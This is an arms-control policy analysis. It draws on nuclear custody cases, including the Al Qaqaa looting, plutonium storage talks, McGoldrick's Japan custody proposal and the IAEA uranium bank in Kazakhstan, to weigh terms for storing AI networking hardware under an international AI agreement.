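In Iraq, the state lost its sealed explosives because the government fell. The bunkers at Al Qaqaa, a state explosives complex south of Baghdad, held HMX, a powerful conventional explosive. HMX has civil uses but can also set off a nuclear weapon, so after the 1991 Gulf War the IAEA let Iraq keep it under seal. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and came back in November 2002. Iraq then declared that it had turned 32 of the 228 tonnes of HMX into explosives for quarrying, a claim the inspectors could not fully confirm. They counted the rest in January 2003 and checked seals at the site again in March, shortly before the American-led invasion.

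In October 2004 Iraq's interim government told the IAEA that about 340 tonnes of high explosives, including some 195 tonnes of HMX, had disappeared from Al Qaqaa after Baghdad fell on 9 April 2003. It blamed looting. American officials suggested that Saddam Hussein's government might have moved the explosives before US troops arrived. But an American television crew had filmed soldiers opening bunkers there on 18 April, and the footage showed large quantities of explosives and what looked like an IAEA seal. At least some of the material was apparently still there when American forces reached the site, though some may have gone earlier.

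The seals gave no useful warning here. About 18 months passed between the fall of Baghdad and the letter to the IAEA, because the inspectors had left before the invasion and nobody else was checking. Looters had no reason to care about a seal, and the soldiers had not signed the sealing arrangement. The United States and China are very unlikely to collapse like Iraq, but a smaller depositor or a third-country host might. Switches and transceivers would also attract thieves, since any ordinary data centre could use them.

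### Nuclear-armed states

North Korea, Iran and Iraq were all much weaker than the states that wanted their property monitored. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, and there is little evidence from states that powerful.

In September 1993 President Clinton offered to place American material no longer needed for weapons under IAEA monitoring. Inspectors began work at Oak Ridge in Tennessee in 1994 and later at Hanford and Rocky Flats, monitoring about 12 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in all. There is no public sign that the United States ever took any of it back for weapons. This counts as a success for national custody, but the country had little reason to take the material back, because it held far more of both materials outside the arrangement.

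The legal terms were also lenient. Shea (1993), in *On the Application of IAEA Safeguards to Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium*, written while Shea worked at the agency, pointed out that no nuclear-armed state had a specific duty to submit its surplus material to international control. The agreements available for the purpose were voluntary ones, meant partly to give inspectors experience and partly to spread the burden of inspections more fairly. Shea warned that their conditions for withdrawing material or whole facilities were not consistent with an arms-control purpose. (Shea also discussed giving the IAEA legal possession of material on national soil, which would be a form of international custody.)

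Several of Shea's practical points apply to networking gear. In a store of fixed items, inspectors would aim to detect whether any single item had been removed or tampered with. The cost depends mostly on the number of sites and much less on their size, which favours a few large stores. A state can also protect secrets by presenting its goods in sealed containers, which inspectors can monitor without opening. That would suit a company that didn't want rivals to study its network design, although somebody would still have to check that the containers held working switches when they entered the store.

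From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for monitoring that a state could not simply end. They also wanted the monitoring to cover plutonium still in warhead parts, whose shape and composition are secret. Engineers developed equipment that would measure a closed container and display only whether it passed or failed. The three parties drafted a model agreement, but neither government brought it into force. The project lapsed even though its main technical problems had been largely solved.

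Nuclear-armed states have thus accepted a voluntary monitoring arrangement that they could leave, and abandoned a draft that would have kept them from leaving. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the United States and China would agree to seals on their own warehouses much more readily than to terms that stopped them from opening them.

### Warning and response

Seals and inspectors gave other governments early warning in North Korea and Iran, but did not stop either state once it had decided to act. The warning was fastest in North Korea, where inspectors lived on the site and could report the broken seals at once. In Iran in 2019, inspectors received a letter in advance and confirmed the reinstallation within weeks. The looting at Al Qaqaa went unreported for a year and a half.

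How quickly a warning must come depends on what the owner can do with the goods. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity, defined as 25 kilograms of uranium-235, within one month. Shea doubted that such figures, designed for a state seeking its first bomb, meant much for a country that already had an arsenal, and asked what quantities and deadlines would matter there. Nobody seems to have answered the equivalent question for switches. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues used, 100,000 reconnected chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 12 days. If the owner's crews worked fast enough, the reinstallation and the run could both be finished between monthly visits. A store on national territory would therefore need resident inspectors or seals that report remotely.

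A state that holds its own sealed equipment can also end the monitoring that would reveal its removal. Once Iran ended the monitoring of its stored centrifuges, nobody outside the country could establish what left the hall. Other governments then had to choose between treating the loss of monitoring as a breach and waiting for proof that might never come. An AI agreement could settle this in advance by treating a loss of monitoring as removal of the hardware, with an exception for short technical faults, though this rule would cause some false alarms.

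In North Korea the warning led to very little. The IAEA's board met on 6 January 2003, deplored the removal of the seals and demanded cooperation without setting a deadline. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty four days later. The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. If North Korea's dates are right, other governments had about half a year before the plutonium was ready, but they did not use that time. They had few good options, since an attack on Yongbyon risked a war that could have devastated Seoul, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq.

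The response to Iran was much stronger but came late. The United States had restored its own sanctions before Iran took anything out of storage, so it had less left to threaten when Iran began reinstalling centrifuges. UN sanctions returned only in September 2025, and the bombing came more than five years after inspectors saw the first centrifuges being reinstalled. The bombing wrecked the installed centrifuges but also ended most inspections, which left outsiders less able to judge how much capacity Iran still had. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) described a near-total loss of monitoring at Iran's nuclear sites.

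Parties to an AI agreement would have a response that wasn't available in either case. If China opened its store, the United States could open its own, and vice versa. National custody makes this easy because neither side would need anyone's permission or a foreign carrier. The threat of this response might deter a government from breaking the seals. But a false alarm, or a dispute over a faulty camera, could also lead both sides to open their stores within days, each afraid that the other would do it first.

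## Why was international plutonium storage never adopted?

International custody would remove the owner's right to decide when sealed goods leave the store. Governments have discussed international custody of plutonium since 1946, and the IAEA's statute has included a power to require it since the agency began. Plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel can be used in new fuel or in weapons, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. *The Other Fissile Material* (Carlson, Spector and Pomper, 2018) puts the time a state would need to turn a civil plutonium stock into weapons at months, or by some estimates weeks if it had prepared.

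The first proposal went far beyond storage. In March 1946 a US government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, recommended that an international authority own all the world's fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium usable in weapons) and release it to states in small quantities. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. Berkhout's *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997) describes an authority that would have owned and controlled uranium mines and the plants that produce fissile material, and licensed and inspected other nuclear facilities. The United States would have destroyed its own weapons only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union insisted that the weapons be destroyed first, and objected that the inspections would threaten its sovereignty.

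### The power to require deposits

President Eisenhower revived a smaller version of the idea in 1953, when he proposed an agency that would take in nuclear material from national stockpiles and distribute it for peaceful use. The IAEA opened in 1957 with some of this in its statute. Article XII.A.5, which the IAEA's *International Plutonium Management* (1977) sets out, gives the agency three rights over plutonium and similar material that states recover from reactor fuel:

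- It may approve the method of reprocessing.
- It may require a state to use the material for peaceful purposes, under continuing safeguards (the agency's accounting and inspections), in research or in reactors that exist or are under construction.
- It may require the state to deposit any excess with the agency, to prevent stockpiling.

The agency must return a deposit promptly when the state asks for it, but only for use on the same peaceful terms. Under this wording, a state would apparently have no right to get its plutonium back if it only wanted to keep it at home or had ended its safeguards.

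Article XII of the IAEA's statute has never bound any state in practice. *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage* (Kupp, 1983) quotes its opening words, which limit the agency's rights to its own projects and to arrangements in which the parties have asked for safeguards, and then only "to the extent relevant". Carlson and colleagues point out that the text refers to both rights and responsibilities, which suggests that the founders expected the agency to act. Under the traditional reading, though, the article has no effect on a state until that state accepts it in an agreement of its own. By 2018 no state had done so, and the agency had never used the power.

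The political climate had also changed by the time the agency opened. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that by 1958 some of the main tasks in the statute had become politically impracticable. If an AI agreement gave an international body a general power to demand deposits later, that power could easily become impracticable too. The agreement each party signs would need to state the duty to deposit networking gear, with quantities and dates.

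### Four years of negotiation

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a supposedly peaceful research programme. Around the same time, several other states, including Pakistan and South Korea, tried to buy reprocessing plants. Safeguards required these states to account for their plutonium but did not stop them accumulating it.

The IAEA's head set up a small staff group to study the problem in June 1976. By late 1977 the group had tentatively concluded that the time might have come to activate the deposit power. It wanted a system that would apply to all states without discrimination and regulate the release of plutonium for domestic use as well as for export. It did not regard cost as a serious obstacle, although it doubted that the agency would build a store from its own resources. It worried more about whether the public would accept one.

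An expert group open to all the agency's members began work in December 1978. *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983) reports that the group spent three years developing a single scheme. In early 1982, a group of developing countries proposed a looser one, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original. Turrentine, who worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) that some participants "broke ranks". The final report, in late 1982, forwarded all three schemes without recommending any of them.

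Under the strictest scheme Berkhout describes, the IAEA would have kept all separated plutonium under continuous control. A state that wanted some would have submitted a statement of use, which the agency could have assessed before releasing any. Under the loosest scheme he describes, states would have registered whatever stocks they considered excess and received them back immediately on request. The original scheme presumably fell between these, since the group initially assumed that states would store only the plutonium they did not currently need for reactors, fuel production and research, and would withdraw it under agreed rules.

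The experts disagreed about what counted as excess, on what conditions the agency would release plutonium, and where the stores would be.

Excess plutonium was hard to define because it depended on each government's plans. Carlson and colleagues suggest that a normal working stock is one to three years' supply for the plants that use it. But Russia and India have justified much larger stocks by saying they intend to build breeder reactors, which run on plutonium. The statute seems to rule out this argument, since it mentions only reactors that exist or are under construction. A government with a long-term breeder programme therefore had a strong reason to want a more generous definition.

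The location of the stores was another problem. Another part of the statute tells the IAEA to spread the material it stores so that no country or region holds a large concentration. Yet the agency's staff expected Western Europe to dominate plutonium production and demand until at least the end of the 1980s. Governments were also wary of taking in other countries' plutonium. In March 1982, according to Hansard's *Plutonium Storage*, a British minister told Parliament that Britain did not expect to store any plutonium except what came from reprocessing in Britain. Putting the stores at existing reprocessing plants would have avoided a lot of dangerous transport but left the plutonium in the countries that already had most of it.

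### What governments wanted from a store

Several governments gave their views at the agency's General Conference in September 1980, while the group was still working on its single scheme. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Twentieth Plenary Meeting* (1981) shows that storage had broad support, but that the governments supporting it wanted quite different things from it.

Britain was the most enthusiastic about international storage. It called a storage system a logical extension of safeguards and hoped that the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, would approve one. It also called plutonium an energy source that could last for hundreds of years and was preparing to build a new reprocessing plant. Britain therefore seems to have wanted the system to make plutonium use more acceptable, and to have had little intention of using less. France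 hoped storage would strengthen safeguards but also asked for respect for national decisions that had good technical and economic grounds.

West Germany was more guarded, saying that states would generally accept a scheme only if the conditions were reasonable and took account of their need for an assured supply of fuel. Australia, which exported uranium and wanted guarantees about its use, considered the work very important but warned that a system to satisfy suppliers, consumers and everyone else could take a long time to develop.

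Iraq said that storage should not lead to additional controls. This looks self-serving in hindsight, because inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991. India also resented the existing rules. It did not mention storage in its speech, but it defended every state's right to run its own nuclear programme and complained that the system discriminated between nuclear-armed states and the rest. Any storage scheme that applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons would have faced the same complaint.

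### The right to refuse release

According to Berkhout, the expert group argued mainly over whether the IAEA could withhold a state's plutonium if the agency was not satisfied that the state would use the material peacefully. Both sides had a strong case.

If the agency had no right to refuse, a government that had decided to build a bomb could ask for its plutonium back and get it. The request might alert other governments, but safeguards were already supposed to do that. The store would have added some transparency and perhaps a little delay.

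If the agency could refuse to release plutonium, it could also leave a reactor without fuel. This prospect was particularly unwelcome in 1980, during the second oil crisis, when many governments wanted energy that foreigners could not cut off. France told the conference that it expected nuclear power's share of its energy consumption to rise from 2% in 1975 to 20% in 1985. A declassified US policy paper held by the National Security Archive describes most of the key industrialised countries as even more concerned about energy security than the United States, and therefore committed to large amounts of reprocessing. Reprocessing would have added much less to a country's independence if the country then needed the IAEA's permission to use the plutonium.

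It also mattered who made the decision. If the Board of Governors refused a request, the refusal would come from other governments, some of them rivals or commercial competitors. At the 1980 conference, Iraq and Zaire complained that seats on the board were unfairly distributed. Having the agency's staff decide under fixed rules would have limited political refusals, but it would also have made it harder to stop a government that submitted a plausible but false statement of use.

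The IAEA's head asked the board to let the study continue after 1982, but the board did not approve this. Carlson and colleagues explain that the states with civil plutonium programmes saw no need for multilateral involvement at the time. Berkhout similarly writes that international control more generally failed because governments believed that inspections and national guards were enough, and that the added security would not make up for losing sovereignty over their fuel policy.

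The argument over refusal therefore probably explains why the experts split, while the lack of urgency explains why no major government tried to rescue the project. This fits Fischer's observation that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when things were going well and gave it a larger role after something went wrong, such as the Chernobyl accident. If governments treat AI the same way, they may seriously consider international custody only after an alarming incident, when they would have little time to work out the terms.

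### The voluntary guidelines of 1997

States eventually accepted a reporting system. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Belgium and Switzerland began informal talks in Vienna in 1992, with Japan as the chief sponsor. The end of the Cold War was about to release large amounts of plutonium from dismantled weapons, and Japan worried that its growing civil stock would attract suspicion.

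The United States wanted more than the other participants would agree to. It proposed that states also report their highly enriched uranium, but European countries and Russia refused because they traded it and considered the figures commercially sensitive. It also proposed a timetable for reducing civil plutonium stocks, which the other participants rejected.

The nine governments notified the IAEA in late 1997 that they would follow the resulting Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium, and the agency published the text in March 1998. Each state publishes an annual statement of its civil plutonium and agrees to consider the balance between supply and demand, allowing for "reasonable working stocks", which the guidelines do not define. Before plutonium crosses a border, both governments must be satisfied with its intended use, the amount and the timetable. The governments thus accepted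 much the same test for foreign trade that the expert group had failed to agree on for release from a store, but they did not accept outside judgement of what they did with plutonium at home.

The guidelines are still in use, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* lists annual declarations from Japan up to August 2025. But the system is voluntary, and nobody checks whether the participants follow it. Japan left 640 kilograms of plutonium out of its statements for 2012 and 2013, and later said it had wrongly believed the material was exempt. IAEA inspectors knew about the plutonium from ordinary safeguards, so the omission was embarrassing but not dangerous. In 2018, Carlson and colleagues reported that the nine participating states met for less than an hour a year.

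The guidelines have not prevented stockpiling either. When countries agreed to them, the world had a surplus of about 150 tonnes of separated civil plutonium. At the end of 2016 Britain alone held 133.5 tonnes, including some that belonged to other countries, and had no settled plan for getting rid of it.

### A proposal for Japan

The most detailed attempt to revive international custody came in 2014 from McGoldrick, a former American official who had taken part in both the storage talks of the early 1980s and the negotiation of the guidelines. McGoldrick's paper, *IAEA Custody of Japanese Plutonium Stocks*, proposed that Japan place its excess plutonium in the agency's custody. Japan then owned about 44 tonnes, most of it in Europe. The 9.3 tonnes in Japan was enough for more than 1,100 bombs by the IAEA's measure. McGoldrick did not believe that Japan wanted nuclear weapons, but China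 had publicly questioned the size of the stock, and most of the reactors meant to use it had no early prospect of restarting.

The scheme would work as follows:

1. Japan would decide how much plutonium to deposit. There would be a presumption that any material it had not used, or assigned to a use, within a set period was excess.
2. Japan and the IAEA would agree on storage sites, presumably at the plants where Japan already kept plutonium. Japan would keep title, its companies would run the stores, and its authorities would remain responsible for security.
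3. To withdraw plutonium, Japan would submit a certificate of use. This would give the quantity, composition, delivery date, destination, timetable and purpose, along with assurances about peaceful use, safeguards and physical protection.
4. The IAEA would release the plutonium as a routine matter, without a debate in its board, for a specific and immediate use that matched the quantity and form requested.
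5. Inspectors would check afterwards that Japan had used the plutonium as it had declared.

McGoldrick also suggested a lock with two keys, so that an IAEA official and a Japanese official would have to act together to release anything. In an emergency such as a fire, the operator could remove plutonium without the IAEA but would have to notify the agency immediately.

These terms address all three of the expert group's disputes. The time limit defines excess without a judgment on Japan's energy policy, and leaving the plutonium where it is settles the location. The certificate gives the IAEA grounds to refuse an unsuitable request, while routine release keeps other governments from reopening the debate with each request. The cost would be small because the IAEA already inspected the sites.

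McGoldrick claims that under international custody, Japan could remove plutonium without authorisation only by seizing it in defiance of the custodian. This is mostly right as a legal point, and custody would be a real improvement on ordinary safeguards. Those safeguards let a state build up a large stock and move it around as long as the state accounts for it, so a state can come quite close to a weapon without breaking any rule. With custody, removing plutonium from the store without authorisation would itself be a breach, so other governments would not have to wait for evidence that some of it was missing or had gone into a weapon.

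The scheme would change much less physically. Japanese guards would still control the building, and a second key can stop a dishonest manager but not a government willing to break the lock. North Korea, for example, cut its seals within days.

A government could also act less openly than by breaking in. It could submit a false certificate, receive a batch of plutonium lawfully and divert it later, although it would have to deceive the inspectors who followed the material. It could assign plutonium to a use on paper so that the material never counted as excess. Or it could try to end the custody agreement. McGoldrick leaves the detailed terms to negotiation, but unless those terms kept the plutonium in custody after the agreement ended, a government could give notice and claim to be taking back its own property. North Korea made a similar argument about the monitoring of its fuel rods. The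 claim about open defiance therefore depends on an exit clause that would still have to be negotiated.

Making a breach obvious helps only if other governments can respond in time. Carlson and colleagues warn that a state could turn plutonium into weapons too quickly for others to stop it, even if inspectors detected the diversion at once.

Japan was also a relatively easy case because it was a close American ally and already accepted full inspections. McGoldrick hoped that nuclear-armed states would eventually put their own surplus civil plutonium into custody, with no right to return it to military use. He acknowledged that this would take "a radical change in mind-set". An AI agreement would need the United States and China to make that change at the start.

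In 2018 Carlson and colleagues recommended reconsidering international storage, with the IAEA able to prohibit any withdrawal unless the state had shown a need for it. A working group of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, in Japan, has also called for stronger guidelines and IAEA custody of excess plutonium. These remain proposals, and the annual declarations continue.

### Defining surplus networking gear

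An AI agreement would have to settle the same questions about excess and release, but not all of the answers McGoldrick found for plutonium apply to AI hardware.

A time limit can identify surplus plutonium because the surplus is the part that nobody is using. Fast networking gear, however, would go into storage because its owner wants to use it. A switch that had been busy every day for a year might be what the agreement was meant to remove. The definition of surplus hardware would therefore have to start from what the permitted uses require.

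Surplus may be easier to define for networking gear than for plutonium. A government's need for plutonium depends on forecasts about reactors, whereas the traffic that a finished AI model generates can be calculated and measured. Running models needs much less traffic between groups of chips than training does, so negotiators could set a maximum speed for those links. Any faster gear at a site with many AI chips would count as surplus unless it was on an approved list. The rule should apply to sites rather than to a country's total stock, because ordinary data centres use much of the same equipment. The switches inside racks would still be difficult to classify, because they are used for both training and running models.

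Operators would also want spare parts, which are the equivalent of a working stock. If the agreement let the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster keep 2% of its roughly 3,100 lowest-layer switches as spares, those 62 switches, joined by a few more, could connect about 2,000 chips. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 2,000 H100s would reach their draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about a year and seven months. An allowance that is harmless under a high cap could therefore defeat a low one. Keeping the spares in the store and releasing them one at a time would be safer.

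### What use would justify release?

The certificate of use would need more revision than the definition of surplus. For plutonium, the main distinction is between peaceful and military use, but a large training run can be civilian and still violate the agreement. It might take place in the same building as permitted work, on the same chips and under the same management. An assurance of peaceful use would therefore be almost useless.

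A useful certificate would have to describe the job. It could list the gear's serial numbers, the site, the number and type of chips to be connected, the work they would do and the gear's return date. Replacing a failed switch would be the easiest purpose to check, because the owner can hand in the broken one. Iran's centrifuge store worked for several years with a similar rule. Moving gear to a data centre without AI chips would also be fairly easy to verify at first, though inspectors would need to return. Scientific computing or AI safety research on a large connected cluster would be the hardest to check, because inspectors would have to distinguish the declared work from a prohibited training run.

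Plutonium is also physically harder to divert after use than networking gear. Once plutonium fuel has been in a reactor, it is highly radioactive, and recovering the remaining plutonium requires a reprocessing plant. A network switch is unchanged after three months on a permitted job and could go straight into a training cluster. Releases of networking gear should therefore be loans with a fixed end date, except for one-for-one replacements. During a loan, the agreement would depend on monitoring what the chips were doing, although removing the gear was meant to make that monitoring less important.

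The custodian's power to refuse requests for release would probably be as contentious for AI as it was for plutonium. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to let a board that included the other decide whether its companies could have their equipment back. One compromise, suggested by McGoldrick's routine release, would let the custodian refuse a request only for reasons that both sides could check, such as an overdue loan, a missing serial number or a site closed to inspectors. The parties would have to agree on the permitted uses before depositing anything, and the custodian would have no authority to change them.

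That compromise would cover ordinary requests, but not a request from a state leaving the agreement. Article XII.A.5 requires prompt return only for peaceful use under continuing safeguards, so a state that rejected inspections would have no right to get its deposit back. Similar wording in an AI agreement would let the custodian keep a departing state's networking gear, much as the draft by Scher and colleagues would take away its chips, but a great power would be reluctant to sign such an agreement. If the agreement instead guaranteed the gear's return on exit, more states might join, but storage could delay a departing state only by the notice period and the time needed to collect and reinstall the equipment.

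## How does the uranium bank in Kazakhstan separate ownership from possession?

The IAEA has never used its power to require deposits, but it has bought and owns a store of nuclear material in Kazakhstan. The Low Enriched Uranium Bank consists of 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound from which manufacturers make reactor fuel, in 60 steel cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the north-east of the country. At most 4.95% of the uranium is uranium-235, enough for ordinary power reactors but far too little for a bomb. The IAEA estimates that the stock could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years.

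Most countries with nuclear power buy their enriched uranium abroad. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, writes that some worry a supplier will cut them off for political reasons. A government can use that worry to justify building its own enrichment plant, which could also produce weapons material after fairly small modifications. The bank's supporters hoped to weaken this argument by offering a supply of last resort to any state that lost its fuel supply for non-commercial reasons.

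Donors funded the bank. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the IAEA could raise another $100 million. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the agency's work on fuel supply until 2012, records that the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Norway had met this condition by May 2009. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, the initial pledges of $150 million were meant to cover set-up and estimated running costs until 2036.

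The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and the first cylinders arrived almost nine years later, in October 2019. Kazakhstan and the agency spent about three and a half of those years negotiating the host-state agreement, which they signed in August 2015. Rauf attributes the length of the negotiations to inexperience on both sides and to the IAEA's demands. The agency also had to get a storage building designed and built, help Kazakhstan improve its nuclear regulations, and make the largest purchase in its history.

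There is no sign that anyone had drawn on the bank by late 2026. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the Ulba plant's statement that nobody had requested uranium since the bank opened, and The Times of Central Asia still put the stock at 90 tonnes in 2026. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, doubted from the start that anyone would need the bank. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* reported his objection that nobody had explained why governments that had refused fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the IAEA.

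### The host-state agreement

The host-state agreement divides the five functions of custody among the IAEA, the Kazakh government and the plant. Its full text, in 19 articles, is in Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016).

The IAEA owns the uranium and the cylinders. Kazakhstan's government, courts and parliament may not search, requisition, confiscate, expropriate or otherwise interfere with the agency's property, wherever it is and whoever holds it. This protection also seems to cover assets that the agency manages but does not own. An AI agreement could define protected property the same way, so that a custodian would not have to buy the networking gear to protect it from the host's courts.

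The site remains Kazakh territory. Kazakhstan's laws apply to the bank and its courts have jurisdiction, except where the agreement provides otherwise. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage, while Kazakhstan covers the electricity, heating and local staff. Germany once proposed to go further with an international enrichment plant, by having the host country cede its sovereign and administrative rights over the land to the IAEA. The IAEA would then have handled licensing, inspections and export controls there itself. Harvey considered this a distant prospect, and the IAEA does not list it among established fuel-supply schemes.

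Kazakhstan's authorities are also responsible for safety and security, and its police must protect the perimeter. The Ulba plant handles the cylinders, and if it closes or fails in its duties, the government must make sure that the work continues. The IAEA has a permanent right of access, although Kazakhstan may escort the agency's staff. The agency may fit its own locks and seals, and install equipment to check that nobody is moving, damaging or seizing the uranium.

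Nobody else may have access to the uranium without the consent of the IAEA's Director General, except for inspections by Kazakh regulators, the plant's work under its contract, and emergencies. The plant must record each of these visits and report it to the agency. The text allows plant staff access for contracted work as well as emergencies, although Rauf describes their exception as covering only emergencies. The people who normally handle the cylinders work for a plant in the host state, so the IAEA depends on its own seals and equipment and the plant's records to know what they do. A team of three IAEA staff and three outside experts reviewed the site in September 2025. According to the plant's own account, *Mission complete* (Ulba Metallurgical Plant, 2025), the team found all the necessary safety and security measures in place and recommended some improvements.

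Kazakhstan has no vote on the release of the uranium. It has promised not to obstruct or restrict the movement of the bank's property, and has exempted that property from export bans. The IAEA must send a list of the goods at least 90 days before any export, and details of the transport and border crossing at least 30 days before.

The promise of free movement is subject to the article on safety and security rules, and an unwilling host would probably use those rules to stall. A regulator could find fault with a cylinder or suspend the plant's licence without claiming the uranium. The agreement limits this risk by tying Kazakh rules to IAEA standards and requiring Kazakhstan to immediately report any legal change that might affect the bank.

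If the IAEA and Kazakhstan can't settle a dispute by negotiation, three arbitrators decide it, and their decision is final. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third. If a side hasn't chosen within six months, the President of the International Court of Justice can choose for it, and the same limit applies to the third arbitrator. A host could therefore delay the start of the tribunal by about a year. A state waiting for fuel could not bring the case itself, because only the IAEA and Kazakhstan are parties to the agreement.

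These terms would be much too slow for networking gear. A host could withhold a depositor's gear for more than four and a half months, Rahman's figure for the longest practical training run, before the arbitrators had met. The depositor would want to be a party to the custody agreement, with access to a tribunal whose members the parties had already appointed.

The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years. It renews automatically for another ten unless either side gives written notice at least a year before the term ends. The first term ends in January 2027, so the deadline for notice has passed, and neither side appears to have given it. In May 2026, Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed a plan for nuclear cooperation until 2036, according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan, IAEA sign roadmap for long-term nuclear cooperation through 2036* (2026).

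The agreement can end mid-term only by mutual consent, or a year after one side gives notice that the other has committed a material breach. The provisions needed to wind up the bank then stay in force. If Kazakhstan's breach ended the agreement, Kazakhstan would pay to move the uranium abroad, and in most other cases the IAEA would pay. Kazakhstan could not easily argue that its duties had lapsed with the agreement, as North Korea did about its seals, because the agreement covers what happens after it ends and Kazakhstan never owned the uranium while it was in the bank.

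### Who decides on release, and how long delivery takes

The Director General decides whether to release uranium and keeps the board informed. The IAEA lists five criteria, which the board approved in advance:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means.
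- The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in that state.
- The board is not considering any problem with the state's safeguards.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will apply to the uranium it receives.

The state must also sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

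Letting an official apply published criteria partly solves the problem that divided the plutonium experts in the early 1980s, when governments feared that rivals on the board would refuse them their own material. But the fourth criterion still gives the board some influence. Harvey notes that a majority of its 35 members could dismiss a spurious accusation against a state that wanted fuel. A hostile majority could presumably also keep an accusation open. Harvey concedes, too, that a government in dispute with the agency, such as Iran's, may not see the Director General as neutral.

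The board could agree on these terms partly because they don't require a state to give up enrichment or to accept the stronger inspections of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Many developing countries distrusted the idea of a fuel bank. Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, reports that some saw such schemes as an attempt to create a cartel of suppliers and deny others their right to nuclear technology. Fourteen of the board's members at the time belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 countries that had urged caution. An AI store could not win support by leaving its depositors unrestricted, because its purpose would be to restrict them.

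Governments that export nuclear material often keep a right of consent, called a flag, over where it goes next. Some suppliers wanted to keep this right over uranium they sold to the bank. The IAEA's staff objected that a supplier could then block a release that met every criterion, and insisted on buying uranium free of such conditions. Networking gear could be subject to similar conditions, because US export rules can still apply to American technology after its sale. A neutral custodian might therefore need an American licence to return a Chinese company's switches. The parties would have to waive such controls before anyone deposited hardware.

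The IAEA does not seem to have published a target for delivery times. The best guide is the bank's first delivery, from the French company Orano. It went by road to the French coast, by sea to Russia and the rest of the way by rail. The IAEA said the trip took more than four weeks and that it was now confident it could use the same route for a release. With the 90 days' notice to Kazakhstan, a lawful shipment to Western Europe would take about four months. It could be quicker if Kazakhstan waived the notice or the IAEA gave it while still negotiating the sale. A factory would then have to convert the uranium and make it into fuel for the particular reactor.

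The IAEA has the cylinders recertified at set intervals so that they always meet international transport rules, which avoids further delay. A facility storing AI hardware would need a similar routine if the depositor wanted the hardware to work when it was returned.

### The route through Russia or China

The IAEA's staff wanted a host that already handled enriched uranium and was well located for international transport. Kazakhstan met the first condition much better than the second. In his *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, praised Kazakhstan as the world's largest uranium producer and a country that had given up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. But Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the nearest seaport, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail.

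The host-state agreement would therefore be of little use without the consent of Kazakhstan's neighbours. In June 2015 the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. As Rauf describes it, Russia may not tax, restrict or interfere with the bank's cargo, and Rosatom must ensure that it passes safely and on time. The IAEA signed a similar agreement with China in April 2017, which opened a second route out of Kazakhstan. It also needed contracts with carriers, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* reports one signed in September 2018 with Tenex, a Russian nuclear trading company.

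Rosatom is a major seller of enriched uranium, so a state might turn to the bank because Russia had cut off its fuel. It would then need either Russia or China to let the replacement through. The transit agreement forbids Russia to interfere, but the uranium might still not get past the border, even if Kazakhstan kept all its promises.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that transit agreements don't guarantee delivery. Governments can promise free passage, but a cargo also needs insurers and shipping companies. In July 2022 S&P Global reported that Cameco, a Canadian uranium company, had delayed deliveries from its joint venture in Kazakhstan because insurers were cancelling cover for shipments through St Petersburg. Energy Intelligence's *Kazatomprom's Batyrbayev on the Trans-Caspian Route and Alashankou* describes the growing pressure that year on Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national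 uranium company, to secure a comparable route across the Caspian and Black Seas because of the threat of sanctions on Rosatom.

The Russian route has nevertheless stayed open. Creamer Media's *Kazatomprom says geopolitical tensions yet to disrupt uranium exports* reports that in March 2026 Kazatomprom was still exporting without interruption through both Russia and the Caspian. Fergana News' *Kazakhstan to Transport Uzbek Uranium to France via Russia* reports a contract to send 500 containers of Uzbek uranium to France through St Petersburg by mid-2026. These shipments are only indirect evidence for the bank, because they are ordinary commercial cargo, largely unenriched uranium. The IAEA's transit agreements are with Russia and China, so it would presumably need further consents to use the Caspian route.

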